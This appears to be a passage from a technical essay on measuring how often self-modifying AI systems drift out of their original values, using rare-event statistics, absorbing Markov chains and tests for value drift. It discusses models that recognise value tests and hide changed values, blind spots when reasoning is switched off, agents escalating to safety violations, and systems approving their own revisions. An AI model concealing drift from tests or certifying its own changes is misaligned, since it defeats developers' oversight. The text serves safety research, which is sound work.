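Measuring the escape rate directly is infeasible for the largest models. A laboratory that retrains its largest model four times a year would need 1,250 years to complete 5,000 rounds, and running them in parallel would cost as much as 5,000 retrainings.

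The developer also needs a system much safer than the limit. If the true rate were 0.0003, half the limit, 5,000 rounds would pass without an exit only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of no exits, the true rate would have to be below about 0.000045.

The estimate also depends on how the developer divides the rounds among replicas. In the worked example with firm, strained and lost states, a firm system cannot be lost in its first round, so 5,000 replicas that each start firm and run for one round would produce no exits, whatever the long-run rate. Fifty replicas that run for 20 rounds to settle and then for another 100 would give 5,000 useful rounds.

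Testing many checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, from a single run saves money but provides less evidence than testing the same number of separate runs. If a developer saves 5,000 checkpoints during one round of retraining and all of them pass, that is evidence about only one round, because neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, and if one passes, the next almost certainly will too. Even checkpoints a full round apart are related. In the worked example, a strained system is often still strained a round later, so 5,000 successive rounds give only about as much information about how often the system is strained as 1,000 independent observations.

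If a chain has settled into its quasi-stationary distribution, it survives 5,000 rounds with probability $\lambda^{5000}$, exactly as if the rounds were independent. One long run without an exit therefore gives the same upper limit on the escape rate as many short ones with the same total number of rounds. But this assumes that the effects of a run's early history eventually fade. Suppose one lineage in five acquires a flaw at the beginning that gives it a 1% chance of exiting per round, while the others never exit. A single lineage then has an 80% chance of surviving 5,000 rounds, which would seem to show that the rate is below 0.0006. Fifty independent lineages of 100 rounds each have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one exit.

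### Splitting a rare exit into common steps

Physicists and engineers rarely wait for rare events to happen unaided. One of their methods, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. It needs a progress score that rises as the system approaches the exit. Suppose a developer uses a drift index, where a settled system usually scores below 0.05 and counts as having exited at 0.20. The procedure has three stages:

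1. Run settled systems and count how often the index climbs from below 0.05 to 0.10. Suppose this happens in one round out of ten. Save a complete copy of the system each time.
2. Start 400 new runs from these copies, with fresh random seeds. Stop each run when its index either reaches 0.15 or falls back below 0.05. Suppose 40 runs, or 10%, reach 0.15. Save those too.
3. Start 400 runs from the 40 saved systems and stop each one when it either exits at 0.20 or falls back below 0.05. Suppose 24 runs, or 6%, exit.

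The escape rate is the frequency of the first climb multiplied by the chances of continuing:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.06 = 0.0006 \text{ per round}.$$

If the first stage uses 400 rounds and runs in the other two stages average three rounds each, the procedure takes 2,800 rounds. The estimate's standard error is about 29% if the outcomes are independent. Reaching the same precision by waiting for unaided exits would take about 20,000 rounds. The advantage grows for rarer events, since a rate 1,000 times lower would need three more stages of this kind instead of 1,000 times as many rounds. In practice the error is larger than 29%, because the 400 runs in the last stage descend from only 40 systems and may share their peculiarities.

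*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) identifies two practical problems: estimating each conditional probability efficiently and choosing the levels. Adaptive versions of the method choose the levels during the simulation. For example, the developer could set each new level at the score that the top tenth of runs exceed.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, though *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) describes the field as being at an early stage. The work so far estimates the chance of a rare output from a fixed model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used adaptive splitting to estimate how often small transformers would choose particular tokens whose true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

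In their comparison, methods that searched for inputs leading to the token often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method avoided zeros by recombining parts of the network's activations as if they were independent, but it tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's method was less biased, but the overestimating method could score better when they penalised underestimates heavily. A developer estimating the risk of value loss might well prefer a method that errs on the high side.

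A related method, the weighted ensemble, gives an unbiased estimate even when the progress score is poor. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies it to partly written responses. Applied to training, it might start with 100 replicas, each with a weight of 0.01. If one replica's score rises, the developer replaces it with 20 copies of weight 0.0005. The developer also removes some of the low-scoring replicas and raises the weights of the rest to keep the total at one. The estimated probability of exit is the total weight of the replicas that exit. Copying a replica divides its weight, so running more copies of dangerous-looking replicas does not inflate the estimate.

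Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average for any progress score, but a bad score makes it erratic. If most exits happened in a single jump, like the refund that changed the customer-service agent's behaviour, the score would not rise beforehand and the developer would copy the wrong replicas. Most studies would then report a rate near zero, and a few would report one far too high. Multilevel splitting has the same weakness, so a result of zero from either method is reassuring only to the extent that there is evidence that the score rises before an exit.

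### Sampling the settled state with Fleming–Viot particles

Splitting begins with settled systems, and a developer needs a way to obtain them. The Fleming–Viot method, which Lelièvre describes for molecules, produces them as follows:

1. Start several hundred replicas inside the value-preserving set.
2. Run them all for one round, each with its own randomness.
3. Replace every replica that has exited with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
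4. Repeat.

Copying survivors keeps the population the same size and has the same effect as looking only at systems that have not yet exited. With many replicas and enough rounds, the population therefore approaches the quasi-stationary distribution. In the worked example, a population of 500 would settle at about 470 firm and 30 strained systems.

Di Gesù and colleagues recommend the Gelman–Rubin test for judging when the population has settled. For an AI system, the developer would average some measurement, such as a value score, over all the replicas in the current round and compare this with the average over all replicas and all rounds so far. When the two averages agree for several well-chosen measurements, the population has probably settled. The number of rounds this takes estimates the settling time. If most replicas exit before then, the set is not metastable and the developer should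 not report a single rate.

Once the population has settled, the escape rate is the number of exits per replica per round. Counting exits takes as many replica-rounds as the direct method. The escape rate also equals the average chance of exit across the settled population, so the developer can reduce the computation by separately measuring the share of the population that is strained (6%) and a strained system's chance of exit (1%). Both are far easier to measure than a rate of 0.0006.

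A settled population also saves waiting time. In the parallel replica method, the developer runs $N$ settled copies at once and stops at the first exit. If that exit happens in round $m$, and the lowest-numbered copy to exit in that round is number $j$, then

$$N(m-1) + j$$

has the same distribution as the exit time of a single system. With 500 copies, an exit by copy 37 in round 4 corresponds to an exit time of 1,537 rounds. The amount of computation is unchanged, but the developer waits 4 rounds instead of 1,537.

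All these methods require saving a copy of the training state and restarting from it. A complete copy includes the weights, the optimiser's internal variables, the agent's memory, tools and acceptance test, and the current position in the training data. A researcher with an open model can save all of this. The copy cannot include the decisions laboratory staff would make when choosing data for the next model, so rounds that depend on human decisions need either a fixed rule to replace them or a different method.

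### An absorbing chain fitted to agent behaviour

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) fitted a model of this general form to real agents. They gave Claude Sonnet 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment and collected 357 records of its actions, averaging about eight steps each. After every step they assigned the agent one of five risk levels, based on the most sensitive data it had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. The table gives the estimated probabilities of moving between levels in one step.

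| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | under 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. This follows from how they built the chain, in which no agent can recover from a violation, every other level leads to one, and no state represents finishing a task safely. Even if agents could move back to lower levels, every level would still lead to a violation in the end. Similarly, strained systems in the worked example can recover but are still certain to be lost eventually.

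If an agent at the critical level also had a 7% chance per step of completing its task, its chance of ever committing a violation would fall from one to one half. In the actual records, 186 of the 357 runs ended in a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents complete tasks and stop, and they base their predictions on a limited number of steps.

The fitted chain is not metastable either. Because agents never move down a level, the survivors collect at the critical level and the hazard settles at 7% per step, but most runs end before that happens. The relaxation time is $1/\ln(0.93/0.81)$, or about 7 steps, while the mean exit time from the critical level is only 14.

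Pooling different kinds of task also made the mild level look more dangerous than the critical level, with a 46% chance of a violation within five steps compared with 30%. Mild levels were common in communication tasks, all of which ended in violations, whereas only 3% to 4% of debugging and system administration tasks did. Within each kind of task, higher levels were more dangerous, as expected. A developer who pooled replicas retrained on very different data could make the same mistake.

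The chain failed a formal test of the Markov property, since using the previous level along with the current one raised the accuracy of next-step predictions from 75% to 82%. It was still useful as an alarm. On 72 new runs, it flagged 36 of the 38 that ended in violations, on average nearly four steps before the violation, and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 34. The model describes steps within one task by an agent whose weights never change, so its rates don't measure how quickly values are lost over rounds of self-modification. The fit does show that a few hundred records are enough for a coarse chain when exits are common.

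### Errors in the value test

A study of rare exits needs a value test with a very low false alarm rate, because a false alarm looks like an escape. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan measured false alarms by testing each version of a model twice and comparing the two sets of answers. On questions about whether the model would seek extra resources or power, 2 of 40 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference although nothing had changed, which matches the 5% expected by chance. If a developer used such a test after every round, a stable system would appear to exit after 20 rounds on average. Over 5,000 rounds, there would be about 250 false exits, compared with 3 real ones at an escape rate of 0.0006 per round.

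Repeating the test on the same saved version would remove most false alarms. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from randomness in the model's own answers, and the AI judge contributed only 2% to 16%. If the errors are independent, requiring three failures in a row would cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.0125%, or fewer than one false exit in 5,000 rounds. The developer could check this with sham rounds, in which the system goes through every step of the procedure without being changed.

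Requiring three failures in a row also makes real exits easier to miss. With 30 questions, Kaplan's test had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 3 percentage points in a model that almost always gave the aligned answer, and the same chance of detecting a shift of 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. It would detect such a shift three times in a row only 51% of the time. A miss does little harm if the shift is permanent, because the developer tests again after the next round and would usually find it two rounds late. Detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many questions.

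The test should also compare each version with the original system. A decline of one point per round would be too small to detect from one version to the next, but after ten rounds it would amount to ten points. All the tests should run on the same server, since Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between servers.

Blind spots are more dangerous than random misses because repeating the test does not reveal them. Kaplan fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model could reason before answering, its score for declining extra resources and power was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have recorded no exit, and the change could have appeared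 as soon as a customer turned reasoning off to save money.

Measurements of the model's internal activations did reveal the change, but they also responded to harmless training. Training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful content. A developer who used this reading to define exits would therefore get false alarms unless they compared each replica with a control trained on harmless data.

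If the value test can detect only a fraction $s$ of the possible kinds of exit, weighted by how often they occur, then $n$ rounds without a recorded exit show only that

$$p < \frac{3}{ns}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, 5,000 clean rounds rule out rates above 0.0012 instead of 0.0006. But $s$ is usually unknown. It can be estimated by deliberately altering some replicas and checking whether the test detects the changes, as Kaplan did, but the estimate applies only to those alterations. AI judges also rated the questions in Kaplan's study 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. If a system recognised such questions and hid its changed values, $s$ would be close to zero, and no number of clean rounds would give a useful limit.

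## Where the model stops applying

An escape rate measured over past rounds predicts the rate in later rounds only if the same process generates them. The basic theory assumes that the transition kernel stays the same, that every successor belongs to a known state space, that the state includes everything relevant to the next round, and that the value-preserving set never needs revision. Real AI development can break each of these assumptions, but there are usually warning signs, and a less ambitious method often still works.

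### When the kernel changes

Training methods and AI abilities change quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a laboratory retrained its model every three months, the time horizon would grow by about 78% per round. The system in the three-state worked example had a relaxation time of 2.5 rounds, or seven and a half months at this pace, and the time horizon would more than quadruple in that period. The process would therefore change before the system could settle into its quasi-stationary distribution.

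An agent that rewrote itself every hour would relax in an afternoon, before outside conditions had changed much. Its hazard would gradually change with the escape rate of the current kernel.

Changing the value test has a similar effect. Oçafrain (2017), in *Quasi-stationarity and quasi-ergodicity for discrete-time Markov chains*, proved that if the exit set ever changes, no distribution among the survivors can stay the same from round to round. Such a distribution would have to be quasi-stationary for both the old exit set and the new one, which is impossible if the system can reach every state in each set of surviving states, because the two quasi-stationary distributions would cover different states.

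Suppose a developer of the three-state system in every second round applies a strict test that fails strained systems as well as lost ones. All the survivors of each strict test are firm, and one round later 2% of them are strained. The hazard alternates between zero and 3.4%, but the developer can treat two rounds as one, which gives a constant hazard of 3.4% per pair. Oçafrain uses the same method to show that the average time a surviving system spends in each state still converges when the exit set changes periodically. *Q-processes and asymptotic properties of Markov processes* (2018) extends this result to more general processes and to boundaries that gradually stop moving. Neither result covers a boundary that keeps moving without a repeating pattern.

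To detect a changing kernel, a developer could start groups of replicas on different dates and compare them at the same age. If the replicas started in July exit more often in their tenth round than those started in January, the process has changed. A single group could not show this, because its age and the date increase together.

The survival formula $(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$ still holds when the hazard changes from round to round, but using it to forecast survival requires an assumption about how the hazard will change. If the hazard starts at 0.0006 and grows by 10% per round, the chance of surviving 50 rounds is about 49%, compared with 97% if it stays constant. Over the first ten rounds the chances are 99.0% and 99.4%, so an early record would hardly help distinguish a growing hazard from a constant one.

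### A basin that moves too fast

A system can also leave the value-preserving set because the set moves away from it. Suppose an assistant's original values include protecting its users' privacy. What this requires changes as the assistant gains access to their email, then their bank accounts, then their medical records. Picture the ideal behaviour as the centre of a basin that moves a distance $v$ in each round, while retraining closes a fraction $a$ of the gap between the assistant's behaviour and the centre. The gap then follows the earlier repair equation, with the basin's movement in place of the disturbance,

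$$g_{k+1} = (1-a)g_k + v,$$

and approaches $v/a$. If the basin extends a distance of 1 on each side of its centre and $a = 0.1$, the assistant can keep up only if $v$ is below 0.1.

| Movement per round, $v$ | Gap that the system approaches | Round in which it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Never |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | Never |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 23rd |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 7th |

These escapes need no noise, and the basin keeps its width and pull. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) named this rate-induced tipping in *Tipping points in open systems*, and distinguished it from escape caused by noise and from bifurcation, in which the stable state disappears or becomes unstable. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes it as a fast shift of the whole landscape while the system stays roughly where it was.

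Ashwin and colleagues derive the same ratio $v/a$ for continuous motion with a linear pull, but they also show that it can be very inaccurate when the pull weakens with distance. In one of their examples, the linear estimate of the critical speed, which uses the pull near the centre and the distance to the edge, is four times too high. If the same were true of the assistant, even $v = 0.05$ would be too fast.

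The total distance the basin moves matters as well as its speed. If the basin moved at 0.2 per round for six rounds and then stopped, the gap would peak at 0.94 and the assistant would recover. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) proves that a species whose habitat moves can die out through rate-induced tipping, provided the habitat moves far enough. It leaves open whether a single critical speed separates survival from extinction, so in complicated cases slowing down might not always help.

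Noise makes a moving basin more dangerous even below the critical speed. If the basin moves steadily, measuring positions relative to its centre gives a problem with a fixed kernel, so an escape rate exists again. But at $v = 0.05$, the assistant sits halfway to the edge. With a linear pull and Gaussian noise, the exponent in the exit time is proportional to the square of the remaining distance, so it falls to a quarter of its value for a stationary basin. An exit time of about $e^{20}$ rounds, or 490 million, would become about $e^5$, or 150.

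Deeley, Ashwin and Feudel (2026), in *Quantifying combined rate- and noise-induced transitions in a multiscale system*, found this kind of effect in the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a simplified description of a nerve cell. They used multilevel splitting to estimate how often weak noise pushed the model into a long excursion away from rest. Excursions became exponentially more likely when they added an outside change that was too slow to cause one by itself, because the system and the threshold moved towards each other. The excursions were temporary, so they are analogous to the start of value loss but not to its permanence. Noise also sometimes prevented an excursion that an outside change would otherwise have caused.

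Growing fluctuations and slower recovery often precede tipping, but they may come too late to help. Deeley and colleagues cite work by Ritchie and Sieber in which both signs were delayed when noise and a moving parameter acted together. A developer could instead measure the two speeds directly. Testing a frozen copy of the assistant under each round's new conditions would show how fast the basin was moving. Displacing another copy and timing its recovery would provide an estimate of $a$. If $v/a$ came close to the edge, the developer could add more corrective training or release new abilities more slowly.

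### Following a group instead of a fixed region

When both the kernel and the boundary change, a developer can still ask which systems stay together over a particular period. In *Transport in time-dependent dynamical systems*, Froyland, Santitissadeekorn and Monahan (2010) developed a method for this using finite-time coherent sets. They look for one set at the start of the period and another of equal probability at the end, such that nearly everything in the first ends up in the second. If 1,000 replicas start in the first set and 970 finish in the second, the coherence ratio is 0.97.

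Without noise, any starting set would have a ratio of 1 if the final set were defined as wherever its members landed. Froyland and colleagues therefore require the pair to stay coherent under small random disturbances, which excludes sets that the motion has stretched into thin threads.

To find the pairs, they divide the starting states and the final states into cells. Let $p_i$ be the probability of starting in cell $i$, $P_{ij}$ the probability of moving from there to final cell $j$, and $q_j$ the resulting probability of finishing in cell $j$. They form the matrix

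$$M_{ij} = \frac{\sqrt{p_i}\,P_{ij}}{\sqrt{q_j}}.$$

The largest singular value of the matrix is always 1. If the second largest is close to 1, the corresponding vectors can be used to divide the starting cells and the final cells into matching groups. The method located the Antarctic polar vortex, a mass of rotating air that moves and changes shape, in weather data. *An analytic framework for identifying finite-time coherent sets in time-dependent dynamical systems* (Froyland, 2012) extended the method to general Markov processes with continuous states, which could in principle include retraining.

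The starting and final cells don't have to describe the same things, so the method could compare an old model with a differently built successor. It can also link several periods. If ten successive pairs each have a ratio of 0.99, and each pair's final set is the next pair's starting set, at least 90% of the original group stays inside the sets throughout. The group might still have drifted far from its original values, so the calculation needs a separate test of values. *Detecting the birth and death of finite-time coherent sets* (2021) covers sets that hold together for only part of the period. All these calculations describe a past period and, unlike an escape rate, don't provide a forecast.

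### Successors with new parts or new concepts

A successor with a new architecture may have no counterpart among the old states. Its concepts can also change, and the original goal may then no longer have a clear meaning. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent's goal might be to prevent the deletion of files, while its successor uses encrypted storage that never deletes anything. If the successor loses every encryption key, nobody can read the files, but a test that counts deletions would still show none.

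Whether a successor is still in the value-preserving set is undefined until the developer specifies how new states translate to old ones. One translation might count a lost key as a deletion and another might not. Warning signs include a test that suddenly becomes much easier and evaluators who disagree about how to score an answer. If translations disagree, the developer could report a range. For example, if 20 of 1,000 successors fail under every reasonable translation and 60 fail under at least one, the loss is between 2% and 6%.

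Goertzel recommends that every change to a structure a value depends on come with a map from the old structure to the new one. Database engineers already do this when they reorganise stored data. In Goertzel's design, the repair rules use the map to find where to reattach the value. Engineers can also check whether the rules rebuild the same value when run in different orders. If the result depends on the order, the system never had one definite value, and a translation would have to choose between the alternatives.

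The measure of distance between goals may also change. Goertzel considers a system that revises this measure along with its goals and compares each new measure with the previous one. To argue that the goals and the measure still settle, Goertzel introduces a fixed measure outside the system that covers both together. The argument can fail if the system's own measure keeps changing too fast. The translation problem also remains, because whoever chooses the fixed measure has to decide how different two concepts of "deletion" are.

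Even if all the states have clear translations, there may be no limit to their number, and then, as earlier examples showed, a quasi-stationary distribution may not exist or may not be unique. *Domains of attraction of quasi-stationary distributions for an absorbed random walk* (2026) studies a simple case that could represent a system's stock of safeguards. The number rises by one at rate $b$ and falls by one at a higher rate $a$, and the process ends at zero. Each quasi-stationary distribution has its own escape rate, up to a maximum of

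$$(\sqrt a - \sqrt b)^2.$$

With $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, the escape rate can take any value above 0 and up to 1. But if the starting number of safeguards has a fixed upper limit, the process always approaches the distribution with the fastest escape rate. A slower rate requires a starting population that includes a few systems with enormous numbers of safeguards. A developer who measured such a population would overestimate how long an ordinary system lasts.

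The exit time is undefined if nobody can draw a boundary around the original values. Fernandez and colleagues propose a quasi-stationary distribution that needs no exit set and describes systems that have not yet reached long-run equilibrium. They prove that these surviving systems approach such a distribution when the chain is reversible, though which one can depend on where they started. For irreversible chains, they give counterexamples in which the survivors' distribution cycles instead of settling. Self-modification is probably irreversible in this sense, so this alternative may not be available.

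### Histories and values that the state leaves out

If the recorded state omits part of a system's history, two systems that look identical can have different futures. Suppose the worked example applies only to a system's first period of strain, and that in every later period the chance of loss is 0.05 per round instead of 0.01. A developer who studied young systems would predict a mean exit time of 1,650 rounds, but the true mean would be about 410. Comparing firm systems that had never been strained with firm systems that had recovered would reveal the problem, and recording in the state whether a system has been strained before would fix it.

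Longer histories are harder to include. With five coarse states, recording the last three rounds gives up to 125 combinations, and most would have too few observations to estimate the rate of a rare exit. The developer could use a longer lag between observations, or estimate survival directly from complete runs without assuming the Markov property. The direct estimate would apply only to systems with similar histories, run for no longer than the ones in the study.

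A model that recognises a test can pass it after its values have changed, so some of the missing information may be about the values themselves. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the questions that looked most like tests showed at least as much drift as the others, but Kaplan could not rule out that test recognition had affected the results.

### What undecidability rules out

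Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no program can correctly decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a proposed rewrite is safe. Such a program would let a developer avoid statistics altogether. The argument relies on Rice's theorem (1953). If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

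The extension to self-modification goes as follows:

1. Let a computable rule turn each program into its successor, and call some behaviours safe and all others unsafe.
2. Say that a program preserves its status if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe.
3. Assume that programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour. Whether a program preserves its status then depends only on what it computes.
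4. Assume also that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program which never gives any output is unsafe and stays unsafe. Some programs then preserve their status and others do not.
5. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it preserves its status.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor. This does not follow from the theorem, as one of the paper's examples shows. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rule changes it to give an output only for the input 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm can answer correctly by always predicting that the successor will be unsafe.

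The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 when given 0, and each rewrite makes it respond to 0 as it previously responded to 1. A safe program's successor will then be safe only if the current program outputs 0 when given 1, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. So a fully general verifier is impossible, even if it only has to judge programs that are safe now.

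A verifier that sometimes answers "don't know" can still be useful if the system rejects every rewrite it cannot verify. The developer can also restrict the allowed rewrites to a small set that never makes a safe program unsafe, in which case the theorem does not apply. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and another in which the system must supply a proof of safety with each action. Both options rule out some useful changes. They also contradict the paper's claim that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certificates, since a system that switches between a thousand verified versions keeps changing and stays verified.

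The paper makes a similar argument against using one advanced AI to supervise another, because the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The proof assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself, so it doesn't apply to a frozen supervisor. However, a frozen supervisor might eventually fail to understand the system it supervises.

Statistical tests also remain useful, within limits. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of programs that pass every test in every round and fail just outside the tested inputs. The construction depends on knowing the tests in advance, so a developer can defeat it by drawing the inputs at random after the successor is final, though very rare failures could still go unnoticed. The theorem also gives no information about how often real rewrites are harmful, so it is compatible with a very low escape rate.

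### Revisions that are not failures

The model treats every departure from the value-preserving set as a failure, but some departures are improvements. A developer may find a mistake in the original goal, or an agent may learn something that gives it good reason to change its values. Such changes raise the escape rate just as corruption does.

The problem is worse in Goertzel's theory, where goals regrow after damage. A reader commenting on his essay objected that the score measures distance from the current goal, whether the change is damage or a justified revision. The acceptance test compares the size of a disruption with the system's capacity for repair, and ignores the content of the change. The system could therefore treat a correction to a firmly held value as damage and restore the old goal. If repair removed 20% of the remaining distance in each round, it would undo 59% of the correction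 within four rounds and 89% within ten.

The best reply comes from the essay itself, in which Goertzel accepts that goals will change and wants to prevent only changes that happen by accident or through unsupervised, poorly considered self-modification. An approved correction could come with a map specifying what the repair rules should restore from then on. The developer would have to update both the goal's written statement and the memories and habits from which the old goal could regrow. The same repair process would then protect the correction.

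This reply answers the worry about restoring old goals but not the one about judging content, because someone still has to decide which corrections deserve approval, and the repair mechanism cannot. Another reader of Goertzel's essay pointed out that repairing one value may damage others, so a system with several values may be unable to return to its starting point, and nothing in its dynamics makes that starting point special.

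Philosophers have proposed standards for such decisions. Goertzel discusses reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for a state in which a person's principles and particular judgements support each other after repeated revision. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more and had reflected on and discussed their values together. Both standards allow goals to change for good reasons. But as Goertzel acknowledges, neither is precise enough to program, so they can't yet be used to define a value-preserving set.

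In the meantime, a developer can count approved revisions and unexplained changes separately. Suppose 9 of the 12 exits in the earlier study of 200 replicas had been corrections that people approved in advance. The rate of unexplained loss would then be 3 in 19,400 rounds, or about 0.00015 per round, instead of 0.0006. After an approved revision, the developer would define a new value-preserving set and restart the count.

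The measured rate of loss depends on who approves the revisions. Gumbau Mezquita notes that a system would always pass a safety standard that changed to match whatever it did. If the system could approve its own revisions, the measured rate would fall to zero however far its goals moved. Even independent approval can fail over many rounds, as in the earlier example where 12 rewrites, each acceptable to the version before, turned an agent against its original goals. The developer should therefore measure the distance from the original goals as well as from the latest approved ones.

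A copy of the system saved before a change can help show whether the change was accidental. The developer could run the copy 100 times with different random seeds, each time giving it the evidence that supposedly justified the change. If it made the same revision in 90 runs, the evidence probably caused the revision. If it did so in only three, the original change was more likely an accident. Persuasive but false evidence could also convince it in 90 runs, so people would still have to check whether the reasons were good.
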